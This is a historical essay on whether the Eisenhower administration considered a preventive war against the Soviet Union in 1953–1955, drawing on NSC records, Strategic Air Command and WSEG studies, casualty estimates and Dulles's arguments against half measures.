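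The officers who wanted to use the American lead feared what the Soviet Union would do once it caught up, while Eisenhower feared what permanent readiness would do to the United States even if the Soviet Union never attacked. The break-even rule left out harms of this kind, and including them can completely change its result. In the first invented case, a strike counted as 10 points of harm, plus 5 for the risk of a second war. If the loss of free government through endless mobilisation counts as 15 points, a strike does no more harm than waiting, even with no chance of a later war.

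Eisenhower had already answered this in July, when he told the task forces that no individual freedom would survive a global war. If he was right, a strike would lose those 15 points as well. The loss is then the same either way, and the threshold returns to 0.30. Fear of dictatorship at home is a reason to start a war only if the war would leave the country freer than mobilisation would.

Eisenhower's aides took the memorandum as a reason to change course. Dulles told Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, that the president thought the United States would have to plan assuming Soviet hostility if Moscow rejected a fair offer. Cutler understood such plans to mean permanent mobilisation. He warned that keeping the existing policy for long might provoke the free world "through frustration into armed conflict", and he saw new proposals to Moscow as safer.

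Eisenhower then looked for such proposals himself. Three days after seeing Dulles, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union each hand over some of their fissile material for peaceful use, an idea that became his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December. He also asked for facts about the Soviet test. Strauss (1953), chairman of the commission that made American nuclear weapons, replied on 17 September in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*.

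The memorandum is best read as an open question. The passage should be taken seriously, because Eisenhower was writing privately to the official he relied on most in foreign policy, not trying to provoke discussion in a meeting. But over the following weeks he tried to prevent the conditions he had described, which is hard to reconcile with wanting war.

### The October debate and NSC 162/2

The full National Security Council (1953) discussed the third step of his argument, the cost of permanent readiness, on 7 October. It was considering NSC 162, a draft of the new basic national security policy that set out the drafters' disagreements as "Side A" and "Side B". Side A put military security first. Side B, led by the Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget, saw damage to the American economy as a second threat alongside Soviet power.

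Eisenhower immediately asked whether Side A would keep to its position if that meant general mobilisation and tight economic controls. He said the position, taken to its "ultimate limit", led to "out-and-out regimentation". Americans might willingly make such sacrifices for two or three years, he said, but no eloquence would persuade them to do so indefinitely. He added that the United States "could lick the whole world" if it was willing to adopt Hitler's system.

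Eisenhower plainly did not want regimentation. He was pushing a position to its extreme to see whether its supporters would follow, and he may have done the same when he talked about war. He was also willing to raise drastic ideas in the opposite direction. On 31 December 1953, in a memorandum catalogued as *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy* (Eisenhower 1953), he asked what abolishing atomic weapons would do to the American strategic position, though asking did not mean he supported abolition.

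George Humphrey, the secretary of the treasury, said the government ought to spend more than it was spending if it expected a Soviet attack within a year or thought it "might be compelled to attack the Soviet Union", but less if it faced a threat that would last for decades. Eisenhower was inclined to agree with him about the long run. This is some of the best evidence that Eisenhower was not planning to strike before atomic plenty, since a president with that plan would have had strong reason to spend heavily at once.

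At the same meeting, Eisenhower also said he did not think anyone present considered the cost of winning a global war against the Soviet Union too high to pay. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in July that winning such a war would be worse than losing it. In October he may have been thinking of a war that the Soviet Union forced on the United States, but the record does not make this clear.

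The Council then came to paragraph 43-c of the draft, which said the United States should not start aggressive actions involving force against Soviet bloc territory. Allen Dulles, Secretary of Defense Wilson, the Joint Chiefs and Harold Stassen, who ran foreign aid, wanted to leave it out. Eisenhower said he too preferred to remove it, because any proposal to use force there, "whether overt or covert", would need a prior Council decision anyway. The Council struck the paragraph.

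Eisenhower's objection to a flat ban kept preventive war available in a narrow sense, since the ban would have excluded an attack on the Soviet Union. But it would also have excluded much smaller operations, such as armed covert action in Eastern Europe, and his mention of covert force suggests that he had these in mind. The reason he gave was that such decisions should come to the Council one at a time, and he did not argue for any particular use of force.

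His comments on nuclear weapons that day also suggest that he did not want to start a general war. He told the Joint Chiefs to count on using the weapons if a general war broke out, but not to plan on using them in "minor affairs". He said that using them in some places would look as though the United States were "initiating global war". He also wanted the allies' understanding before the government announced any decision to use them.

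The National Security Council (1953) adopted the finished paper, NSC 162/2, on 29 October. Six of the nine paragraphs in its last section, on reducing the Soviet threat, were about negotiated settlements. NSC 162/2 called for the United States and its allies to be ready to resist Soviet pressure and to negotiate "prior to the achievement of nuclear plenty". Advocates of early war had used the same point as a deadline for fighting. NSC 162/2 replaced NSC 153/1, the June paper that had repeated Truman's rejection of preventive war. Explicit new wording on preventive war came only at the end of 1954.

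### The questions of mid-1954

By the following summer the deadline seemed much nearer. For a Council meeting on 24 June 1954, officials on the Planning Board prepared NSC 5422, which the National Security Council's *Tentative Guidelines Under NSC 162/2 for FY 1956* (1954) set out in draft. They compared the intelligence estimates of Soviet strength made in 1953 with those of 1954:

| Soviet capability | 1953 estimate for 1953 | 1954 estimate for 1954 | 1953 estimate for later years | 1954 estimate for 1959 |
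|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total explosive power of the nuclear stockpile | 6 megatons | 25 megatons | 25 megatons in 1957 | 172 megatons with tested designs; 860–4,300 with designs thought possible |
| Largest weapon | 0.5–1 megaton | 1 megaton | 0.5–1 megaton in 1957 | 10 megatons |
| Medium jet bombers | 1 prototype | 20 | 50 by mid-1955 | 600 |

Analysts now thought the Soviet stockpile already had the explosive power they had previously expected it to reach in 1957. Anyone who believed in striking before atomic plenty could conclude that the United States had three years less to act than it had thought.

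The Planning Board expected the United States to keep its superiority in nuclear weapons and delivery systems. It also expected that between 1956 and 1959 an all-out nuclear war would "threaten the survival of Western civilization and the Soviet regime", which would give both sides strong reasons not to start one. The officials disagreed about whether to build larger forces that could fight without strategic nuclear bombing or keep relying on nuclear weapons. They also disagreed about whether to look again at disarmament, because some doubted that any agreement would be safe. None of the options they set out involved going to war before this mutual deterrence took hold.

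Historians report that in the discussions of NSC 5422 Eisenhower asked whether the United States should get ready to fight now. He may have meant preparing an attack, but he may equally have meant mobilising in case the Soviet Union became bolder. The Planning Board had predicted that it would, since growing nuclear strength would let Moscow take more local risks without expecting general war.

The question makes good sense as a challenge to his advisers. They had described a future in which a war could destroy Western civilisation, and they proposed to live with that danger by adjusting forces and alliances. Eisenhower was asking about the option they had left out, much as he had asked Side A about regimentation. But he had privately put a similar question to Dulles in September, and the new estimates gave him reason to ask it again. He could have been unsure of the answer himself and still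 have used the question to test his advisers' thinking.

There is much less evidence that he was recommending war. He put the matter to the National Security Council as a question, and the Council went on planning for a long contest. At its 209th meeting it took up NSC 5422/1, a revised draft that still consisted of guidelines under NSC 162/2 for the 1956 budget year. The Planning Board had also warned that some allies might choose neutrality if general war seemed imminent. The United States could then have lost the forward bases on allied soil that Eisenhower had mentioned to the Solarium teams.

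### The limits of the evidence

The surviving documents vary in how close they come to Eisenhower's own words. The memorandum of 8 September is the closest, because he wrote it himself. The State Department's editors found no full record of the discussion at the Solarium presentations, so the remark about winning a global war survives only in Cutler's list of points. A Council official summarised the debate of 7 October the next day, and a summary can easily change the emphasis of what was said. The printed text also breaks off in the middle of Eisenhower's question about Side A's policy towards the Soviet Union, just before the Council discussed the ban on using force.

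These gaps leave doubt about his tone and how often he raised the subject, but they matter less for judging what he did. Through the autumn of 1953 he chose a military budget that the country could sustain for many years, and he offered Moscow a first step towards atomic cooperation. Neither choice would have helped him start a war within the next few years.

The documents cannot show how he would have answered his own question if the conditions in the September memorandum had come about. He wrote that Americans would then be "forced to consider" starting a war, but not that they should start one or what would count as the right moment.

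## Would a first strike have worked, and at what cost?

For a preventive strike in 1953 or 1954 to succeed, the Air Force would have had to find and destroy the Soviet bombers and bombs before they could be used. The allies would have had to keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe, and someone would have had to end the war and govern the Soviet Union afterwards. American analysts studied most of these problems between 1953 and 1956, but usually while planning for a war that the Soviet Union would start, so their figures need some adjusting to apply to an American first strike.

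Five studies matter most to this question. A subcommittee led by Idwal Edwards, a retired Air Force general, wrote the National Security Council's *Summary Evaluation of the Net Capability of the USSR* in 1953. The U.S. Navy's *Briefing given to the representatives of all services at SAC Headquarters* (1954) consists of notes by a naval captain, Moore, on what Strategic Air Command told about 30 officers in Nebraska on 15 March 1954. The historian David Rosenberg printed these notes under a phrase of Moore's, "A Smoking Radiating Ruin at the End of Two Hours", together with the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12*. In the WSEG briefing, the Joint Chiefs' technical analysts told Admiral Radford in early 1955 what American atomic plans would achieve. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,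 reported on the danger of surprise attack. Eisenhower described the fifth study in his diary on 23 January 1956 (*Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower*, 1956).

| Study | Whose first blow? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council subcommittee, 1953 | Soviet, by surprise | Damage to the United States up to mid-1955 |
| U.S. Navy notes on SAC, March 1954 | An American attack from prepared positions, without saying who started the war; separately, a Soviet surprise attack on SAC | Bombs delivered; American bombers lost |
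| Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, early 1955 | Left open | Effects of the American offensive planned for July 1955 |
| Killian panel, February 1955 | Both sides compared | When either side could strike decisively |
| Eisenhower's diary, January 1956 | Soviet | Damage to both countries |

### Finding the bombers and the bombs

One Strategic Air Command (SAC) plan in March 1954 covered up to 1,700 aiming points, including 409 airfields. Crews trained with plates that imitated what their radar would show over a target, and SAC had made plates for 90 percent of its assigned Soviet targets. According to the U.S. Navy notes, technicians made the plates from old intelligence data. They had tested the method by making plates of American cities from old data and comparing them with current radar pictures.

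The method worked because rivers and factories stay where they are. But a crew could reach the right runway and find that the bombers had left. The United States had no regular way to check for bombers deep inside the Soviet Union until the U-2 spy plane began flying over it in July 1956.

Analysts at the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group found gaps even in the list of fixed targets. The American plans for mid-1955 covered 645 airfields in the Soviet bloc but left out about 320 known emergency airfields. Fallout might make a quarter of those unusable for a time, but Soviet bombers would still have at least 240 to use.

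The bombs were harder to find than the aircraft. The group estimated the Soviet stockpile at 284 weapons but thought it might be as small as 190 or as large as 426. The plans assigned 25 American weapons to attack the Soviet atomic industry. These attacks would stop almost all production of new bombs for a year, provided that American intelligence had not missed much of the industry and could pinpoint some plants whose exact positions were still unknown. They would not destroy finished bombs stored elsewhere. Edwards's subcommittee considered the American stockpile "virtually invulnerable" to atomic attack from the air, and if Soviet storage was nearly as good, a strike would have to destroy the aircraft instead.

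### Destroying them before they flew

SAC's preferred attack would have used all 735 of its heavy and medium bombers. They would have crossed the Soviet warning screen from many directions at once and dropped 600 to 750 bombs within about two hours. The attack depended on moving bombers and tankers to overseas bases beforehand. If the bombers flew from the United States with tankers waiting abroad, SAC could deliver about 400 bombs. If they flew from four American bases and refuelled on the way, it could deliver about 200.

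These preparations would have made a surprise attack harder. The National Security Council subcommittee estimated in 1953 that SAC needed three to six days to launch its first strikes. If the United States chose the date, it could use those days to prepare, but hundreds of bombers and tankers would be arriving at bases in Britain, Morocco and elsewhere during that time. If Moscow noticed, it could scatter its own bombers or attack first.

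Even without advance notice, Soviet commanders might have had up to two hours between the first radar contact and the last bombs. That could have been enough time for many of their bombers to get away. SAC estimated that, under average assumptions, it would lose 69 percent of its own force to a Soviet attack without warning, 23 percent with two hours' warning, and 10 percent with six. Soviet crews had probably practised dispersal less than SAC's had, and airfields near the border would have had less warning, but nobody in Washington could say how many bombers would escape.

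The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group tested a case very favourable to the attacker, in which only 5 percent of Soviet aircraft survived, but called it improbable. The group also assumed that every American weapon reached its release point, which it described as the most unrealistic assumption in the study. In a month of Strategic Air Command training missions, 16 percent of bombers had turned back before reaching their targets, even though they faced no enemy fire.

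Even so, once it had repaired a few airfields, the Soviet Union could still send 75 bombs against the United States and 85 percent of the rest against American overseas bases and the allies. These figures can be reconstructed from the number of surviving aircraft. Five percent of 1,530 medium bombers is about 76 aircraft, and 5 percent of 3,570 light bombers is about 178, enough to carry 85 percent of the remaining 209 bombs. The calculation assumes that each surviving aircraft carries one bomb and that the whole stockpile survives.

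Edwards's subcommittee expected a fifth of Soviet bombers to turn back and a tenth of the rest to be lost to accidents and similar causes. It expected American defences in mid-1955 to shoot down 27 percent of the bombers that reached them, and a tenth of the bombs dropped to fail or miss badly. At those rates, about 35 of the 75 bombs would explode on target, or about 44 if the aircraft that turned back tried again.

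The subcommittee estimated that 47 bombs on American population and industrial centres in 1953 could cause up to 9 million casualties, perhaps half of them deaths, though it thought the true figure might be half as high. Scaled roughly to 44 bombs, that is up to about 8 million casualties, including up to 4 million deaths, about ten times the American deaths in the Second World War. Defences already on alert would probably have done better than these figures suggest. But the subcommittee assumed 80-kiloton bombs and no deliverable Soviet hydrogen bomb before mid-1955, whereas by 1955 the analysts allowed for one-megaton Soviet weapons.

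Even if only 1 percent of the aircraft had survived, rather than 5 percent, as an advocate of striking first might expect if a real surprise caught nearly all of them on the ground, about 15 medium bombers could still have put about nine bombs on the United States. Some 36 light bombers could have reached bases and cities in Europe. A strike in mid-1954 was more promising than one a year later because the Soviet stockpile was smaller, but the United States would still have needed almost complete success against targets it could not fully locate.

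The analysts gave three reasons for doubting that the offensive could neutralise Soviet atomic forces: American bombs might arrive after the Soviet Union had launched its own, some airfields were left out or assigned weapons that were too weak, and intelligence was incomplete. Striking first would have removed only the first problem. More bombs could have dealt with part of the second, but choosing when to attack would not have filled the gaps in SAC's intelligence on Soviet airfields and aircraft.

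General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC, understood the value of striking first. At the March briefing, an officer asked how his plans fitted the national policy of never striking the first blow. LeMay answered that he was not advocating preventive war, but the United States would not hesitate to strike first if pushed far enough into a corner. His director of operations said only LeMay knew exactly how SAC would fight.

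In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue that a state can deter attack with a force that survives and can do unacceptable damage in return, however large its opponent's arsenal. The earliest crisis they examine is Cuba in 1962, so their cases do not settle what was true in 1954. But by the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's figures, the Soviet Union was close to having such a force by mid-1955, with far fewer weapons than the United States.

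### Protecting Western Europe

Western Europe was much easier for the Soviet Union to hit than the United States was. In January 1955, the National Security Council judged that Soviet forces could already cause "widespread devastation" in major allied countries but only "serious damage" in the United States (quoted in Condit, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956*, 1998). Soviet light bombers could easily reach West Germany, France or Britain but could not cross the Atlantic.

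The Soviet army could also have kept fighting after its cities were destroyed. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group estimated that existing stocks would supply Soviet bloc forces for four to seven months, if someone could still distribute them. Fuel was the most likely to run short. But stocks and refineries in West Germany, east of the Rhine, held more than enough for a year of Soviet operations in Europe, and the analysts found no allied plan to destroy them.

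The analysts judged that a Soviet army attacking in every theatre could break through the main allied line in central Europe within one or two months. They thought that about 100 more American atomic weapons for use against troops, beyond the 135 assumed for the region, would give the allies a fair chance of holding for five or six months. The extra weapons would help only if the allies controlled the air, the Soviet Union used no atomic bombs on allied troops, and the defenders were strong enough to make Soviet units bunch together into worthwhile targets. If Moscow put its whole ground effort into central Europe, the analysts thought the allies had too few troops to hold, however many bombs they used. They admitted that their report contained no analysis to support this last judgement.

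The air battle over central Europe would have been just as close. If the Soviet Union had hit allied air bases with 50 atomic weapons, the allies would still have had a better than even chance of winning, but with 75 they would probably have lost. A successful American first strike would have helped the allies, since Soviet commanders might then have had trouble delivering either number. But 5 percent of the Soviet light bombers could in theory carry 178 atomic weapons. Allied artillery in central Europe would also have run short of ammunition in the third month.

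American planners expected a land war even if the nuclear exchange ended quickly. In one later Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluation of a Soviet surprise attack, the nuclear exchange lasted 14 hours, and the Soviet plan included strong land offensives in Europe and the Middle East. A preventive strike would have given Moscow at least as much reason to order such offensives, because much of the attack would have come from bases on allied territory. The 1955 briefing contained no estimate of West European deaths, although Europeans would have suffered the consequences of most failures in the plan and were unlikely to accept that willingly.

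### Ending the war

LeMay thought that planning for about 30 days of war was enough. Moore took this to mean that LeMay was convinced he could finish a third world war in a month, and noted that LeMay had earlier estimated 60 days and then 45. The notes contain no explanation of how the Soviet Union would surrender.

The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group tried to find out whether a first strike would work. It estimated that the planned offensives would cause 77 million casualties in the Soviet bloc, including 60 million deaths. They would strike 118 of the Soviet Union's 134 major cities and kill between 75 and 84 percent of the people in those 118. The group asked Max Millikan, a social scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, how this would affect the Soviet will to fight. He consulted eight other scholars, and they found no basis for a quantitative answer. The analysts could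 say only that the losses would be calamitous and that whether those losses would end the war was a matter of judgement.

This conclusion was more cautious than the 1949 Harmon Report's, which expected bombing to leave the population's will unbroken. The planned destruction had grown enormously since then, and evidence from smaller attacks was a poor guide to its effects. But an advocate of preventive war needed a reason to believe the Soviet Union would stop fighting, and the experts could not give one.

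SAC planned to bomb airfields and industrial centres in the same two hours, which left no time for the early negotiations that Project Control had wanted. The analysts expected the attack to destroy the centres of government along with the cities, which would leave fewer people able to order the Soviet army in Germany to stop.

A strike limited to bombers and atomic plants would have killed far fewer people than a wider attack and left a government with the authority to surrender. But that government would also have kept its army, most of its industry and some of its bombs, and would have had strong reason to retaliate. The more the United States spared, the more it would have had to rely on Soviet leaders surrendering after an unprovoked attack.

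### Governing what was left

Eisenhower thought even a complete victory would leave the United States with an impossible task. In July 1953 he asked the Solarium teams what the United States would do with Russia if it won a war. In June 1954 he gave a fuller version of this objection, which historians place in a talk to senior officers and defence officials at Quantico, the Marine Corps base in Virginia. If the United States could destroy the main Soviet cities within a day, he said, it would then face a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government, no communications and a starving population. He asked what the civilised world would do about it.

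Like his Solarium remarks, this objection applied to any war with the Soviet Union. It is stronger against preventive war, because a country under attack has to fight regardless of the aftermath, while a country choosing whether to attack can decide against war because of it. His audience included the people who would have had to carry out the strike.

The casualty estimates of early 1955 support his description. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group cited studies finding that a city could barely keep its survivors alive once half its people were casualties. In the 118 Soviet cities, at least three-quarters of the people would have died. The analysts expected no significant industrial recovery for at least a year. The Soviet Union had about 190 million people, so even if all 60 million deaths in the bloc had been Soviet, some 130 million people would have survived, many without food, fuel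 or medical care.

Keeping the Soviet Union disarmed without occupying it, as an advocate of preventive war might have proposed, would still have required inspectors on the ground and troops to protect them. Project Control's planners had hoped to supervise a defeated Soviet Union largely from the air. But the attack on the atomic industry was supposed to stop production for only a year, and the planners were unsure where all the plants were. Without inspectors, the Americans could not have known whether somebody was rebuilding the plants or had hidden finished bombs, and they might have faced the same decision again in a few years.

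Occupying the Soviet Union would also have been difficult. Eisenhower had governed the American zone of defeated Germany, a far smaller country that the United States occupied with three other powers. The studies described here contain no estimate of the troops, food or money that occupying the Soviet Union would have required.

### Low losses in 1954, high losses later

Advocates of preventive war replied that however bad a war in 1954 might be for the United States, a later one would be far worse. The casualty estimates support this argument, at least for Americans.

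Edwards's subcommittee had found that the United States could survive a Soviet attack up to mid-1955. It estimated that a surprise attack would cause at most 9 million American casualties in 1953 and 12.5 million in 1955, assuming an average of an hour's warning. With no warning, perfect aim and almost every Soviet bomb directed at the most crowded cities, casualties would rise to 24 million in 1953 and 31 million in 1955. The attack would initially stop a third of American industry in 1953 and two-thirds in 1955. But it would destroy or badly damage no more than about 30 percent of the American aircraft able to deliver atomic bombs, and the subcommittee expected the United States to retaliate heavily and go on to fight the war successfully. An American first strike would presumably have reduced American losses.

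Less than three years later, Eisenhower described a very different outlook in his diary after a briefing on what an atomic war with the Soviet Union would do to the United States. According to historians who quote the entry, the economy would collapse almost completely for six months to a year, and the states would have to improvise a new federal government. About 65 percent of Americans would need medical care, and most of them would have no chance of getting it. The Soviet Union would suffer roughly three times as much damage.

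Sixty-five percent of the population was about 110 million people. An early war, with 8 million casualties from the surviving 5 percent of Soviet bombers, would therefore have harmed less than a tenth as many Americans as a late one. The comparison is rough, because needing medical care is a looser measure than the earlier studies used. But under the break-even rule, a planner who counted only Americans could expect fewer casualties from striking even if he did not think a later war very likely.

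As in the invented cases, counting other people changes the result. Adding 77 million Soviet bloc casualties to both wars means the early war causes about 45 percent as many casualties as the later one. This comparison leaves out West Europeans and the chance of a second war. The figure of 8 million also depends on destroying 95 percent of Soviet aircraft, which the analysts considered improbable.

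The Killian panel complicated the claim that time was running out. It divided the years ahead into four periods:

- In early 1955 the United States had the stronger striking force but was vulnerable to surprise, and neither side could be sure of a decisive attack.
- From about 1956 or 1957 until 1958 to 1960, the United States would be able to strike decisively and the Soviet Union would not. The panel thought American superiority might never be so great again.
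- A period of transition would follow as the Soviet Union acquired more hydrogen bombs and better means of delivering them.
- Eventually, perhaps within ten years, each side would be able to destroy the other whoever struck first.

If the panel was right, 1954 was too early for the most effective American strike. SAC was still waiting for large numbers of hydrogen bombs and for its first squadron of B-52 bombers, which it expected in mid-1956. But waiting would have given the Soviet Union more weapons to retaliate with. The best date for defeating the Soviet Union was later than the best date for keeping American losses low, so an advocate who wanted both had no obvious date to choose. The panel's forecast also came too late to guide the decisions of 1954.

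Eisenhower accepted part of the advocates' military argument. The study in his diary included a case in which a month's warning of an attack hardly reduced American losses. According to historians, he wrote that the only way to reduce them would be for the United States to launch a surprise attack during that month. He thought this would go against American tradition. It also seemed impossible to him, because Congress would have to meet in secret and declare war, and the attack would have to begin before its members went home. Such a strike would have been a response to warning of a Soviet attack, so it was closer to preemption than to anything the Advance Study Group had proposed in 1954.

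## How was preventive war ruled out in 1954?

The Eisenhower administration rejected preventive war in writing during a review of basic national security policy that ran from October 1954 to January 1955. Nobody in the surviving records of the review proposed attacking the Soviet Union. Officials argued instead about whether the United States should press harder on the Communist countries, and accept more risk of war, while it was still ahead. Secretary of State Dulles opposed this, mainly because he thought the pressure would not affect the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

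### What the Joint Chiefs wanted

In October, Lay circulated the summary of existing policy from which the review started (*Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary*, 1954). None of its 42 numbered paragraphs mentioned preventive war. The ban Eisenhower had inherited from Truman had lapsed a year earlier, when NSC 162/2 replaced NSC 153/1. The summary did include instructions that a bold official could use. The United States was to take "selective, positive actions" against Communist control in the free world, make trouble for Moscow in its relations with China and the satellites, and be ready for any early chance to shrink the area under Communist rule.

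Lay attached new intelligence estimates, which were worse than the summer's. For example, they forecast 1,050 Soviet medium jet bombers for 1959, up from 600.

In June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) had already proposed a response to such forecasts. They expected the Soviet Union to neutralise American atomic superiority in the later part of fiscal years 1956 to 1959, and wanted the Western nations to draw up their "just demands" and press them steadily before then. They listed eight steps, all or some of which would show a real change of attitude in Moscow, including free choice of government for the satellite states, the withdrawal of Soviet forces to Soviet borders and the removal of the iron curtain. The Chiefs thought Moscow would concede nothing of substance until it believed that refusal put the regime at risk. They did not explain what the United States should do if Moscow accepted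 that risk and refused anyway.

The Chiefs returned to the subject in November. According to Watson, they complained that the government had not used its existing room for bolder action, but they asked for no change in the wording of NSC 162/2. *United States Policies in Relation to China*, a paper by the Chiefs' senior planners on the Joint Strategic Survey Committee, quoted the instruction about "selective, positive actions" in reply to a paper that Dulles had read to the Council on 28 October. In comments on the same paper, Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, claimed a duty to advise on any national policy that affected military security.

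General Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, joined in the November memorandum but also wanted balanced forces to replace nuclear retaliation as the main deterrent, and security to come before cost. His colleagues refused to adopt these views but forwarded them to Secretary of Defense Wilson. Wilson sent the Council the joint memorandum without Ridgway's views, so its members at first thought the Chiefs were more united than they were.

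### The meeting of 24 November

The National Security Council (1954) planned to discuss everyone's proposals on 18 November, but most departments submitted theirs late, so it met on the 24th. Dulles spoke first. He said nobody could call the United States timid, given the risks it had taken: it had flown aircraft over Soviet territory, shot down Chinese aircraft, helped to bring about West German rearmament and was about to sign a defence treaty with the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan.

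The only general deterioration Dulles saw in the American position was the approach of Soviet atomic plenty. He asked how the United States could prevent it without going to war. In his view, action around the edges of the Soviet bloc would not stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power. That would take action against Russia, because the growth could only be "stopped in Russia itself".

Radford, answering for the Chiefs, said that once the Soviet Union had caught up, the United States could no longer count on Soviet fear of general war, and the Chiefs could no longer guarantee a successful outcome. They believed Moscow would force the issue sooner or later. But before atomic plenty, he said, they could guarantee success in any war, limited or full-scale, that a bolder policy might bring on. If the United States only reacted to Communist moves, he saw nothing ahead but a showdown by 1959 or 1960.

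The guarantee was weaker than it sounded. Radford did not define success, and a few months later the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group could not tell him whether the planned American offensive would end a war.

Eisenhower challenged the forecast of a showdown. If American policy was as futile as Radford claimed, he said, the Soviet Union would get what it wanted without needing to go to war. Cutler, who ran the discussion, suggested that Dulles wanted to avoid provoking war, while Radford wanted to take greater risks without trying to provoke it. Eisenhower impatiently agreed but asked "where and how we got more dynamic". He said several times that he could find no basic difference between the departments.

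His objection gave a good reason to doubt Radford's claim that Moscow would choose war in 1960, but it did not address Radford's fear that the United States would lose one ally after another until it had to fight alone or give way.

Dulles then guessed that the military wanted to order the Soviets to restore freedom to Czechoslovakia by a certain date "or else", and asked whether he was right. He added that action in Indochina or China could not stop the Soviet Union from reaching a nuclear balance, and that the Chiefs had not suggested anything that could. Radford said he could reply "only in a negative way". He described a talk with a French general, Guillaume, about unrest in North Africa, which Radford expected the Communists to use to divide the allies. Dulles asked how the military would solve that problem. When Radford said they would back the Arabs against the French, Dulles told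 him that this was a political decision and the State Department's business.

The Chiefs had said that they could not propose specific actions because any useful ones would be partly diplomatic, economic and political. They wanted a high-level group from several departments to work them out. Radford's colleagues still pressed him for examples, and when he gave a political one, Dulles rebuked him. Although Radford had come to the meeting with a deadline, he left without naming any step that would slow Soviet bomb production.

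The Council told the Planning Board to draft a new policy statement. The Council also discussed a study of what the United States might do "at the risk of but without being provocative of war" before both sides had atomic plenty. Eisenhower said he was tired of abstractions.

### Dulles's argument against half measures

The National Security Council (1954) discussed the new draft on 21 December. Radford was absent, and General Twining, who sat in for him, added nothing to the Chiefs' written comments. Dulles began with some sympathy for the Chiefs, since he had called for a more dynamic policy himself in the 1952 election campaign. Then he remarked that "of course we have ruled out preventive war", and turned to the people who wanted "strong and forceful measures" while American superiority lasted. His argument went as follows:

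1. Such measures would, he assumed, amount to an effort to overthrow the Communist governments of China and Eastern Europe and detach those countries from the Soviet Union.
2. In his opinion, that effort would involve the United States in general war.
3. If it somehow succeeded without war, the Soviet Union would still have its nuclear weapons, unimpaired. The "heart of the problem" would remain.
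4. The allies would never go along with it, so even success in breaking up the Soviet bloc would almost certainly break up the Western one as well.
5. The policy could therefore achieve its goal only if it led to a general war that the United States could win.

The administration had refused to start a war to stop Soviet nuclear growth, so it had no good reason to risk the same war by putting pressure on the Soviet Union. If the pressure had not led to war, it would still have driven away American allies and left the Soviet Union with the same bombs.

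Dulles applied this reasoning to an ultimatum too, in which the United States would announce that any Soviet attempt to take over another free country, such as Vietnam or Finland, would be a cause for war. He thought this might work, but that it would not affect Soviet atomic strength and would be disastrous for allied unity. He also thought the countries it protected would add little to Soviet power if the Soviets took them, except perhaps those in the Middle East.

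George Humphrey, the secretary of the treasury, agreed that preventive war was "obviously out" and added that an aggressive attempt to roll back Communism was out too. Unlike Dulles, he concluded that the United States should therefore withdraw from places it did not mean to defend, such as Indochina and the Nationalist-held island of Quemoy off the Chinese coast, and learn to live by a balance of power as other countries had for centuries.

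Eisenhower objected that if India fell to the Communists, the Middle East would almost certainly follow. He said Humphrey was in effect calling for a situation that would "necessitate resort to preventive war". He meant this as a warning that retreat would lead to the outcome everyone wanted to avoid, but it implies that, seventeen days before he approved the ban, he could still imagine losses large enough to make the United States start a war. Humphrey replied that he had not claimed to outlaw war forever, only to offer a chance of peace for a good many years.

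Neither record contains a vote or debate on preventive war. Dulles and Humphrey both spoke as though the matter was closed, and nobody reopened it.

### How strong was the argument?

Dulles took the refusal of preventive war as given. His reasoning explains why a government that has refused to attack should also refuse dangerous pressure as a substitute, but not why it should refuse to attack in the first place. An advocate of preventive war could even have welcomed his reasoning, since Dulles had conceded that only action against Russia itself would stop Soviet nuclear growth.

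The argument was strong against half measures, but it had two gaps. One was its claim that events in Eastern Europe could not affect Soviet nuclear strength, which was too sweeping. Mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied much of the uranium for Soviet bombs in these years, so losing those countries would have slowed production. But the Soviet Union would still have had the bombs it had already made, and it was more likely to fight for those countries than for almost anywhere else outside its borders.

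Dulles also left out the ultimatum that would have best addressed what he called the heart of the problem, a demand that the Soviet Union stop making bombs and admit inspectors or face war. Like Russell's ultimatum, it needed a government that was ready to attack if the Soviets refused, and Dulles's colleagues were not ready to do that.

Besides stopping atomic plenty, the Chiefs wanted to stop losing ground, and Dulles's argument did not answer that concern. Radford pointed out that since 1945 the Soviet Union had risked general war without deliberately provoking it, and had done very well. He wanted the United States to forestall Communist moves instead of waiting for them. His main example was Indochina, where the French had lost the northern half of Vietnam that summer.

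Wilson, Radford's civilian superior, doubted that more force or more boldness would have helped. He told the Council in November that events over the past two years would have gone the same way even if American military power had been twice as great. The French should have won in strictly military terms, he said, but they had no cause to rally the Vietnamese around. If he was right, a showdown with Moscow would not have addressed the reasons the United States had lost ground.

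The Planning Board partly agreed with the Chiefs. It predicted that after atomic plenty the Communist powers would probably try harder to expand locally, by force or the threat of it, wherever they expected no serious American response. The State Department, the Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget disagreed even with this prediction and put a more hopeful sentence in a footnote. To meet the threat, the Board proposed keeping mobile forces that could fight small wars, much as Ridgway wanted. This did not require a confrontation before 1959.

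Dulles proposed waiting instead. He expected nationalism to grow in the satellites and China to become more independent, until no single leader in Moscow could commit the whole bloc to a sudden war. He may have been right about the long run, but waiting could not produce these changes by the Chiefs' deadline. The Planning Board expected the alliance between China and the Soviet Union to stay strong for the next few years, and it thought Soviet control of Eastern Europe was unlikely to be seriously shaken. Dulles was in effect accepting that atomic plenty would arrive before the bloc loosened.

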